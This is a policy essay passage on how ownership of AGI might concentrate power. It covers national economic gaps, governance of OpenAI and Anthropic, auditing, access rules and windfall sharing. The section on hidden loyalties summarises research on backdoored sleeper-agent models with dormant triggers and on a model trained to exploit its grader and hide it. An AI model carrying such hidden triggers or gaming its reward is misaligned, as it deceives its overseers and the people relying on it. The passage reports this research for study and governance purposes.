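Countries could lose office work sooner, because AI can do it without robots or shipping. If a country earns $10 billion a year from foreign companies that use its call centres, and AGI can do the work for $2 billion, the foreign companies save $8 billion and the owners of the AI and its chips get the other $2 billion. The country loses the whole $10 billion, and its government can't easily tax either group. Its own firms would also send money abroad whenever they used the AI, as in Athey and Scott Morton's "double harm" model.

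A country with little compute would have to rent it from abroad, and in a shortage richer buyers could outbid it. Its access would also depend on foreign governments. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments could also restrict exports of software, for example by allowing companies to export only agents that plan less well or have less autonomy.

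### Why they could catch up

A poor country has more to gain from cheap expertise because it has fewer experts. A district with one doctor for 20,000 people would benefit more from a good AI doctor than a city with many hospitals. A factory that can't hire a chemical engineer could ask an AI how to fix a reactor. The Kenyan experiment suggests that advice alone may help less than expected, but AGI could also do much of the follow-up work, such as keeping accounts and placing orders.

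Open-weight models would prevent a foreign company from cutting a country off completely. A government could keep a copy of a model and run it in its own language for schools and clinics. It would still need chips, electricity and engineers. Sharp and colleagues point out that these become the new limits once the model is free. A small country might afford enough compute for its clinics but not enough to run millions of agents that compete with foreign ones.

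If robot factories don't need skilled workers nearby, as Trammell and Patel expect, poor countries with plenty of sunlight and empty land could attract industry more easily. Foreign owners would take most of the profits, but the host countries could charge them rent and tax. Countries that export copper or other materials for chips and power stations might also do well, though clothing exporters might not.

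Everyone could also buy cheaper goods. A country that fell far behind others might still have better medicine and more electricity than it has today, if it earned enough from abroad to pay for its imports.

How much unequal access to AGI widens the gap between countries may depend mostly on whether growth after AGI comes from knowledge or from machines. If AI discovers how to make a cheap vaccine or a hardier kind of wheat, a poor country can copy it almost at once, unless patents or secrecy prevent it. If growth comes from robots and power stations, someone has to pay for each one, and rich countries can build more of them first. If several companies sold AGI, or a good open-weight model were available, at least the knowledge would probably become cheap. A company that controlled the only AGI could charge poor countries for both the knowledge and the machines.

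## What restrains the leaders of an AI company?

If one company had the only AGI, its leaders could decide how well or badly to treat whole countries unless somebody could overrule them. Directors, shareholders, employees and governments can do so in some circumstances, but they need to know what the leaders are doing and have the power to stop it. Automation could make both harder, because the company would need fewer workers, so fewer people would see what it was doing or be able to stop it by refusing to work.

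### Leaders who own the votes

In an ordinary public company, shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This does little to restrain Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, chairs its board and holds about 60% of the votes, according to the brokerage Webull. His special shares carry ten votes each. If someone owns 13 such shares in a company with 100 shares, and the other 87 carry one vote each, that person has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held just over half of the votes at Google's parent company through similar shares. Elon Musk also has special voting shares in SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026.

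Directors who tried to remove a controlling shareholder could lose their own seats first. Other shareholders can sue, but a lawsuit takes years. Voting control is also the only kind of power that automation doesn't change, because a majority of the votes gives the same control whether the company employs fifty people or fifty thousand.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Only the board could hold the company's leaders to these promises.

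On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had warned against an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017 and had joined the staff in asking for Altman's return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety.

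The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But much of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. If AI had been doing nearly all the work, a mass resignation would have done the company little harm, and the board might have won. It would still have had to stop the AI from taking Altman's orders, which would have depended on who held the passwords. The board might also have known less about what he was doing, because a board that isn't kept informed by its chief executive needs employees who will inform it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

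The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and many of the people most concerned about safety left. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that they wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's licence. The parent company, Unilever, had objected, and it lost billions in market value. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

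### OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the idea in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

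Few boards have such a specific power over a product, but it concerns releases, and the most dangerous model might be one that OpenAI never released. Normally, an internal group assesses each model and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release, so the safety committee can step in only if it learns of a problem. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Stokel-Walker reports two partial exceptions: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote. Fried told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, and that Altman selected the current board.

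### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors, though one of these choices needs an additional approval. In 2023 the trust could choose only one of five directors, and its share was to grow in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust could in principle have Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, removed.

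The seven co-founders choose the other three directors through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders together own a little under 10% of the company, based on share counts in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). People who bought ordinary shares in the November flotation together hold the remaining 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

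No single founder has the kind of control that Zuckerberg has over Meta. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the special share's votes, and if they can't agree, the votes are cast in line with the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust would then have by far the most power in the company.

The trustees may not get enough information to use their power well. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) cites the company's certificate of incorporation, which before the IPO required Anthropic to notify the trustees in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.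 It isn't clear that a secret change to a model's training would require such notice. The trust's founding agreement was still unpublished in October. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, hasn't seen any explicit rule that Anthropic's board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees with distinguished careers elsewhere can risk annoying Amodei, which matters a lot. But they would need someone else to tell them whether a model had a hidden loyalty.

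The trustees also choose their own successors, after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but exempts companies that a single holder controls, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

Before Anthropic's IPO, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried thought this useful because it would stop the trustees from going too far. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of shares, which votes only on certain matters. The founders' need for employee support protects the trust while Anthropic has thousands of employees who think for themselves. If AI replaced most of them, the founders might have to persuade only a few dozen people, all of whom they had chosen to keep.

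### Employees who refuse

Employees usually know more than directors, and they have sometimes stopped their leaders. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. But employees can also protect a chief executive, as those at OpenAI did, particularly when they own shares in the company.

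A company can also use shares to discourage employees from speaking out. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, refused anyway. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out. Employees would have far more money at stake in a company about to reach AGI, and by then its leaders might have little need for anyone who objected.

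### The White House Accord

The main federal arrangement for restraining AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors to check those controls.

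The commitments are voluntary, and no public authority has the job of enforcing them, as Görgen pointed out. A company that ignored them would get bad publicity and would annoy the president. That may be enough to deter companies for now, but it might not deter one that the government couldn't do without.

An auditor that the company pays also has a reason to be lenient. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. AI auditors will have another problem if they can examine only what the company shows them. METR got unusually good access to Anthropic's research, but Anthropic still decided what the public could read about it.

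### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI replaces the employees who could refuse an illegal order, perhaps the AI could refuse it instead. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents be designed to refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. A chief executive who wanted to falsify a report to a regulator would then have to find a willing person or retrain the AI, and either way, more people would know.

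Companies have already adopted something like this in their published rules for how models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI publishes similar rules in its Model Spec. Publication helps because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the rules. They can also notice favouritism that no rule mentions. In July 2025, for example, users of xAI's Grok 4 saw that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. But they noticed because they could use the model and see its searches, which nobody outside a company can do with a model it keeps to itself.

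Training makes models refuse many harmful requests, though users regularly find ways around it. A chief executive may not need to, because AI companies train versions of their models that refuse almost nothing, for use in safety tests. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models. Rules for the public's AI would do little good if the company's leaders could use a model that those rules didn't cover. So Cotra would combine a legal duty to train AI to follow the law with internal controls on retraining, and have a third party verify both.

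The law is also a weak limit on some routes to power. Buying up scarce chips or withholding a model from competitors might be legal, and so might much of what Apex AI did in the earlier story. Governments can change the law, so an AI that always obeys it could end up enforcing a dictator's decrees. Davidson and colleagues propose more specific rules for the riskiest uses, such as military work, hacking and AI research. These would cover more cases, but somebody would have to write them and decide whether an unforeseen use was legitimate.

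### Looking for hidden loyalties

Auditors can look for a secret loyalty by testing how a model behaves, searching the data used to train it and examining its internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed.

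Tests of behaviour alone can easily miss an AI model's loyalty if it stays dormant until the model receives a signal. If the signal is a random string of twelve letters, there are about 95 million billion possibilities, so a billion random tests would have roughly a one in 95 million chance of including it. Ordinary safety training may not remove the loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built a model that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. The model still inserted the flaws after the safety training they tried.

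The three successful teams had the real training data and an opponent who wanted the experiment to be fair. A chief executive could hand over false records, or give auditors a clean model and use another. Auditors would therefore need a tamper-proof log of every large training run and a way to confirm that the model they examined was the one in use. They would probably also need AI to search so much data, but the company's own AI would itself be under suspicion.

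### Making secret changes difficult

One person can do a lot of damage if they can change an AI system without anyone else's approval. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI altered Grok's instructions without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It published the instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

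People noticed this change within hours because it was clumsy and made to a public product, but a loyalty trained into an unreleased model might go unnoticed for years. A company could adopt a rule similar to those banks and armies use: two people must approve every training run and every change to a model's parameters, and each approval is recorded where neither of them can delete it.

Such controls work well against a rogue engineer but less well against a chief executive, who can fire the second approver or order the security team to remove the lock. One of the two approvers would have to be someone the chief executive couldn't fire, such as an auditor or someone who reported directly to the board. This would slow research, and a company in a close race would resent it. If AI did the research, it might start thousands of training runs a day, and the human approvers would have to rely on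 another AI to identify the important ones.

### Protecting people who report

A whistleblower can tell auditors where to look. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a catastrophic danger and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Financial rewards can also encourage people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2011 from penalties their information helped it collect. A similar scheme for AI would have to offer very large rewards to people who could lose shares in a company close to AGI by reporting it.

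SB 53 defines catastrophes mainly by deaths and damage, so an employee who saw a model being trained to favour the chief executive might not know whether the law applied. If the chief executive gives an order to an AI and the AI carries it out, there may be no human witness to report it, in which case whistleblower protections can't help.

The AI could report wrongdoing itself, but it would make mistakes. If an AI had a billion conversations a day and wrongly called the authorities after one in a million, it would make a thousand false accusations every day. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic told Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgement wasn't good enough. An AI workforce that followed these rules would refuse to help with a coup but wouldn't report it to the police on its own initiative, so the chief executive could try again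 with a different model.

### When the government is the danger

Nearly all of these safeguards need someone outside the company with the power to require them, most obviously the government. But Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. A president who could dictate what AI companies train their models to do might not need to own a company to stage a coup.

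In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War responded by designating the company a risk to its supply chain. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The company's refusal mattered because a court was willing to back it against the government.

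The danger is smaller if no single office gets all the powers of oversight. An inspector can examine a model without being able to retrain it, and a regulator can stop a company from using a model without gaining the power to use it. Legislators and courts could have their own technical advisers, so they wouldn't have to rely on the president's account of what inspectors found. This would be slower than giving one agency full control, and a president who wanted that control could cite the speed of AI progress or a foreign rival as a reason to avoid the delays.

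## Would wider access be safer than control by one company?

Dividing the power to oversee an AI company is one way to limit what its leaders can do. Another is to have several companies build AGI, or to let many more people use it. Outsiders could then use their own AI to defend themselves, but criminals could also use AI to attack, so a single careful developer might be safer.

Suppose a company trains a model that finds treatments for patients whom doctors can't help, but that can also break into nearly any hospital's computers. If every hospital used it, it would save 1,000 lives a month. The hospitals need three months to repair their systems, and if attackers get the model before then, 5,000 people will die. Releasing the model to everyone immediately would lead to 5,000 deaths, waiting three months would lead to 3,000, and waiting a year would lead to 12,000. If the only choice is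 when to release it, the company should wait exactly three months.

### The case for a single developer

A company can more easily delay releasing a model if it has no competitors. If a competitor is a month behind, waiting means losing customers, and it may not protect the hospitals, because the competitor could release a similar model first. Attackers get the ability as soon as any one developer releases it. If four companies each have an independent 10% chance of releasing too early, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

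Nobody can protect people from a new virus as quickly as a hospital can patch its software. If a million people had a model that could design a pandemic virus, and one in 100,000 of them wanted to use it that way, there would be ten potential attackers. A single developer could withhold that ability from everyone for as long as necessary. The only good answer for people who favour wide access is to make an exception for such abilities.

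### What goes wrong without a rival

Competition may push a company to release the medical model too early, but a monopolist may hold it back for too long. When the hospitals are ready after three months, the company might claim they need more time, just to keep its own advantage in hacking, and nobody else would have a model good enough to prove it wrong.

Mistakes are also harder to catch with only one supplier. If two models each miss one dangerous drug interaction in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, a hospital that asks both will miss one in 10,000. If every hospital has to use the same model, asking it twice helps much less, and the hospitals all tend to make the same mistakes.

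A company might use its power well and still leave everyone else dependent on its goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could stop being kind at any time. The company's leaders might also behave worse once they no longer needed other people's cooperation, and their positions would attract people who wanted power for its own sake.

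The prospect of a monopoly could make companies more reckless in the race to AGI. Suppose two companies are level, and spending three months on safety tests would cut one company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 20%. If first place is worth $1,000 billion and second place $800 billion, the tests cost that company $60 billion on average. If second place is worth nothing, they cost $300 billion. So even if a monopolist could be cautious, that might come only after years in which caution was too expensive for every company. Fear of Google reaching AGI first has already helped bring OpenAI into the race.

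### One Western project or several?

Governments could avoid that final race by merging the companies before any of them won. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps only slightly. Regulation could also slow the companies down, and competitors sometimes make one another safer by looking for faults in each other's systems and publishing safety research.

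The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Putting all the chips in one project could speed it up, which might make it safer. If the United States were a year ahead instead of six months, it could stop for six months and still be six months ahead. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

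A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would attract more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings for spies to target than the separate companies would.

Forethought worries most that a single project would gain too much power. Fewer outside experts could expose a secret loyalty in its models, and no competitor would force it to sell its best ones. It would also be closer to the government than several companies would be. Careful design could reduce these dangers, for example by letting many firms adapt and sell the project's models, and by banning the project from lobbying and from investing in the media. But the leaders of a single project could change the policy on access once they had enough power, whereas companies in a competitive market sell access because they would lose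 money otherwise.

Forethought is far from certain, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. It tells supporters, "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." It might change its mind if separate companies proved impossible to secure or regulate, or if someone designed a single project that couldn't abandon its own limits. Its researchers put the risk from AI with goals of its own below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher has more reason to want one cautious project.

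The case for a merger looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because a Chinese open-weight model is close behind the best closed ones. A Western merger would concentrate power in the West without giving anyone the exclusive control that the safety argument depends on.

Forethought thinks how well the projects are run matters more than how many there are. One compromise would be a central project that only trains basic models and tests their safety, and that must give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. In the hospital example, the central project would hold the model back for three months, and several companies would then sell medical versions of it.

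### Altman and Amodei

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both say they fear concentrated power. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra he was worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI. He thought fear of losing control of AI could lead to this, because frightened people "feel a need to protect the world" and decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He wanted "people to deeply control the future" instead. Wheatley took these remarks as a criticism of Amodei.

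Altman gave the two dangers more equal weight in a September post, reported by Pace (2026) in *IA, l’allarme di Sam Altman*. He described losing control of AI as unacceptable and warned that one person or company could use AI to impose its view of the world on everyone else. He wrote that avoiding both meant following a narrow middle path. He also welcomed a federal safety framework, according to Revell (2026) in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. But OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, so the people who Altman thinks should control the future do not directly control those models.

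In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should have to pass safety tests, as aircraft do. Qualified outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter" the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. To prevent abuse, Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He wrote that AI may soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

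Critics suspect a commercial motive behind the plan. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting makers of branded drugs design an approval process too expensive for makers of generic ones. The criticism has some merit, because a fixed cost falls hardest on small developers. A $20 million test adds 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion training run, but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. The compute threshold would exempt the smallest developers, but perhaps not the companies behind the leaders, whose competition keeps the leaders' prices down. However, Amodei's commercial interest doesn't reduce the risk that an untested model poses to the hospitals.

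A more serious problem is that blocking a release may not stop the company from using the model itself. In the hospital example, the government would protect the hospitals from outside attackers but could leave one company as the only owner of a tool that can break into all of them. To prevent this, a ban on selling a dangerous model would have to limit internal use too.

### Five ways to widen access

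Governments could widen access without deciding how many companies should build AGI. The table compares five ways to do it.

| Measure | Who enforces it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must sell any model they use internally | An independent inspector | Dangerous abilities go on sale |
| Courts, legislatures, auditors and defenders get access early | A regulator that chooses who qualifies | Everyone else has to wait and trust the choice |
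| Developers publish their models' parameters | Nobody, once the model is out | Nobody can take the model back |
| The government provides compute or its own model | The legislature that funds it | It falls behind, or gives the government too much power |
| Companies must charge fair prices and treat customers equally | A utility regulator | Companies have less reason to build better models |

### Selling whatever the company uses

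Another way to prevent exclusive access would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety work, because the race would be closer. A rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would instead let one company stay ahead while everyone benefited from its lead.

In the hospital example, the company would have to sell its model as soon as its own staff started using it, three months too early. It could sell a version that refuses to help with hacking. If there were a 20% chance that attackers would get around the safeguards, the expected number of deaths would be 1,000, fewer than if the company waited. But the company would still have exclusive access to the hacking ability. A stricter rule could forbid its staff to use any ability that outsiders couldn't buy, except to help hospitals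 find their security flaws. The company would then have a strong reason to get the repairs finished.

An inspector would also need to decide what counts as a model, since automated researchers might produce a new version every day, and what counts as a sale, since a company could offer its best model for a billion dollars a month. To prevent overcharging, Forethought suggests making the leading company provide cheap access to models close to its best.

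Forethought also suggests making the leader sell competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra chips.) Competitors could buy the equivalent of the leader's year-old models if its effective compute grew tenfold in a year, or of its month-old models if that growth took a month. The permitted delay would shrink as progress sped up, when a fixed delay would be most dangerous. But each competitor that bought the medical model would also get its hacking ability, and would have to protect the model from thieves.

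### Letting some people in first

Hospitals and their security teams could get early access to the model while it is kept from most attackers. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was a voluntary version of this, limited to cybersecurity. A law could extend early access to auditors looking for secret loyalties in the model, and to courts and legislatures that would otherwise depend on the company's account of what its AI can do.

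Each new recipient adds some risk. If 200 hospitals get the model, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use it, the chance that at least one does so within three months is 45%. With 20 hospitals the chance is 6%, but most patients would have to wait. A regulator would probably choose large, well-defended hospitals, so patients in poor areas would wait longest.

Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A judge could enforce this by refusing to hear a case until the defence had an equally good model. But when a government sues an AI company, the company would probably have the better AI. Courts would need a similar rule for the government's lawyers, or the company could out-argue anyone who tried to restrain it.

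### Publishing the model

Publishing the medical model's parameters would give it to every hospital with enough compute, but also to attackers, who could retrain it to remove its safeguards. Waiting three months to publish them would protect the hospitals, but not a power station whose owner hadn't made any repairs. If someone discovered a new danger in the sixth month, the government couldn't reverse the release, a power Amodei wants it to have.

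American companies disagree about how open AI should be. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, some officials called for restrictions on Chinese models. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google signed a letter opposing restrictions on open-source AI. According to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter. Some signatories have a commercial interest in opposing restrictions. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if more companies run AI.

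Narechania and Sitaraman point out that openness is a matter of degree. Dominant companies have also used free software to strengthen their position. Google, for example, gave away its Android phone system but required phone makers to install its search engine if they wanted its app store. An AI company could similarly publish a model that works best with its own cloud.

A reasonable rule might be to allow publication by default and forbid it only for models with abilities that defenders can't counter in time. The medical model could be published once hospitals and other likely targets had made their repairs. A model that could design pandemic viruses might never qualify.

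### A public model

A government could build a public data centre and rent out computing time at cost, or it could train its own model. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such public options would increase competition and give other businesses something to build on.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public AI project would bring large benefits. Private investors already put enormous sums into AI, and a public project would have to compete for the same few researchers. In the hospital example, suppose the public model is a year behind and saves 400 lives a month instead of 1,000. Hospitals could use it if the company refused to sell its model or charged too much, so the company could charge only for the other 600 lives. But the public model wouldn't help hospitals defend themselves against the newer one.

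A public data centre would be easier to run well than a public frontier project, because it could run the best open-weight models. If the government did reach the frontier, the state would own the medical model's hacking ability, and intelligence agencies would find uses for it. The legislature could cut the project's funding, but only if it knew what the project was doing.

### Treating AI as a utility

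The law often bars electricity and telephone companies from overcharging customers or unfairly refusing to serve them. Narechania and Sitaraman would adapt several rules of this kind to AI. A regulator could limit prices, require companies to treat customers equally, require different companies' systems to work together, or ban a company from competing with the customers who rely on it.

If the company had to treat all customers equally, a small hospital would get the medical model on the same terms as a large one, and the company couldn't favour clinics it owned. But an AI company, unlike an electricity company, needs to ask what customers will do with its product, because it has to refuse hackers. If the regulator allowed refusals on safety grounds, the company could use safety as an excuse to turn away competitors.

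Goldstein and Salib think utility rules would be disastrous for AI innovation. Utility regulation usually accepts one supplier and has officials decide how good its service must be. That can work for water, where everyone knows what good service looks like, but even the best AI researchers disagree about what to try next. Goldstein and Salib therefore want many companies to make expensive bets, most of which will fail, and would tolerate some duplicated spending to get the few that succeed.

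Price limits can also distort what a company builds. A price set at running costs wouldn't cover training, so the regulator would have to allow some return on investment. If the regulator allows 10% a year and the company can borrow at 6%, the company gains $40 million a year on every extra billion dollars of chips, whether or not it needs them. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this problem in 1962.

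Narechania and Sitaraman argue that innovation suffers too when an AI supplier can favour its own products over its customers'. They also argue against waiting to act, because AI companies would use the time to become more powerful, and antitrust cases take years.

Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. This is sensible advice on price limits while several companies keep undercutting one another, but only if followers stay close behind the leader. If one company gained a lasting lead, its profits would no longer attract competitors who could catch up, so a price limit would do less damage to innovation. Requiring the leader to treat customers equally is easier to defend even today, because it could still earn high profits from a better model but couldn't choose which of its customers succeed. A legislature could pass price rules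 now that would take effect only if the leader's advantage passed a certain size.

Governments would have to choose between some of these policies. Goldstein and Salib note that utility regulation manages a monopoly, while public options and support for new companies try to create competition. A strict price limit on the leading company would make the market less attractive to the companies a government was paying to enter it.

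### Customers don't control what they buy

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Those customers had done nothing to cause the suspension. A foreign hospital that relied on the medical model could lose access in the same way, even if the company had sold it widely and at a fair price.

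A company can also change its model overnight, as Harbour could in the earlier example, and hospitals might not notice if the model began to favour the company's own drugs. Competition would let hospitals switch to another supplier, but each supplier would still decide how to train its own models.

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which a few companies keep power over AI despite fierce competition. In their scenario, world output reaches $672 trillion a year by 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion, together about 6% of that output. Competition cuts their profit margins to 1%, so each earns $100 billion. Customers get nearly all of the gains, but the four companies' boards still decide how the AI behind 6% of the world's economy works.

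Nobody can cut off or alter a hospital's own copy of an open-weight model, but the hospital has no say in what the developer builds next. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest cooperatives, which are companies owned by their users. Hospitals that owned an AI developer together could elect its board and influence how it trained future models. But the hospitals would have to raise the money for that training themselves, and patients and everyone else affected by the hacking ability would have no vote.

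## How could the gains be shared if ownership stays concentrated?

If a small group keeps owning the strongest AI, other people will share in the gains only if part of the income is transferred to them. This could happen through a promise by the company, shares for the public, a tax, or grants of cash or computing time. Some of these would stop working once the company became too powerful for anyone to make it pay. Many would pay only the citizens of countries that have an AI company, and most would give people income but no say over the AI.

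### A promise to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract, before any of them had a serious prospect of extraordinarily large profits, to give away part of any such profits they earned. The amount would depend on a company's yearly profit as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit inside its bracket.

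| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| 10–100% | 50% |

A company with a profit of 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the last 1%. That adds up to 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profit. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $250 billion, roughly $30 for each person on Earth. With a profit of 20% of world output, it would give away about a third, or $1,000 per person.

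These brackets are only an illustration. A company could sign today without expecting to pay much. O'Keefe and colleagues found that no company in history had reached the third bracket and only Saudi Aramco had reached the second. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. They estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, about 60% more than the most generous American company gave in cash in 2015. They argue that American law allows directors to make such a promise because its expected cost is low.

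The expected cost rises quickly as AGI gets closer. If the same payments were five years away and 20% likely, it would exceed $600 billion, and shareholders would have a much better case for stopping the directors. No leading AI company appears to have signed.

A company that had signed the clause might try to avoid paying. It could book its profits in a subsidiary, so the clause would have to cover the whole group. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help much, because the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably couldn't by itself stop a company determined to break the law.

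The clause might also make the race to AGI a little safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that companies that sign it compete for a smaller prize. In the earlier example where second place was worth nothing, three months of safety tests cost a company $300 billion on average. If the winner had to give away half of the prize, the tests would cost $150 billion.

### OpenAI's profit cap

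In 2019 OpenAI put a limit on what its investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI's nonprofit would receive any profits above the limit.

OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025 and gave everyone ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, received a stake of about 26%. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the company's value reaches a certain level. Microsoft got 27%, according to Fortune (2025).

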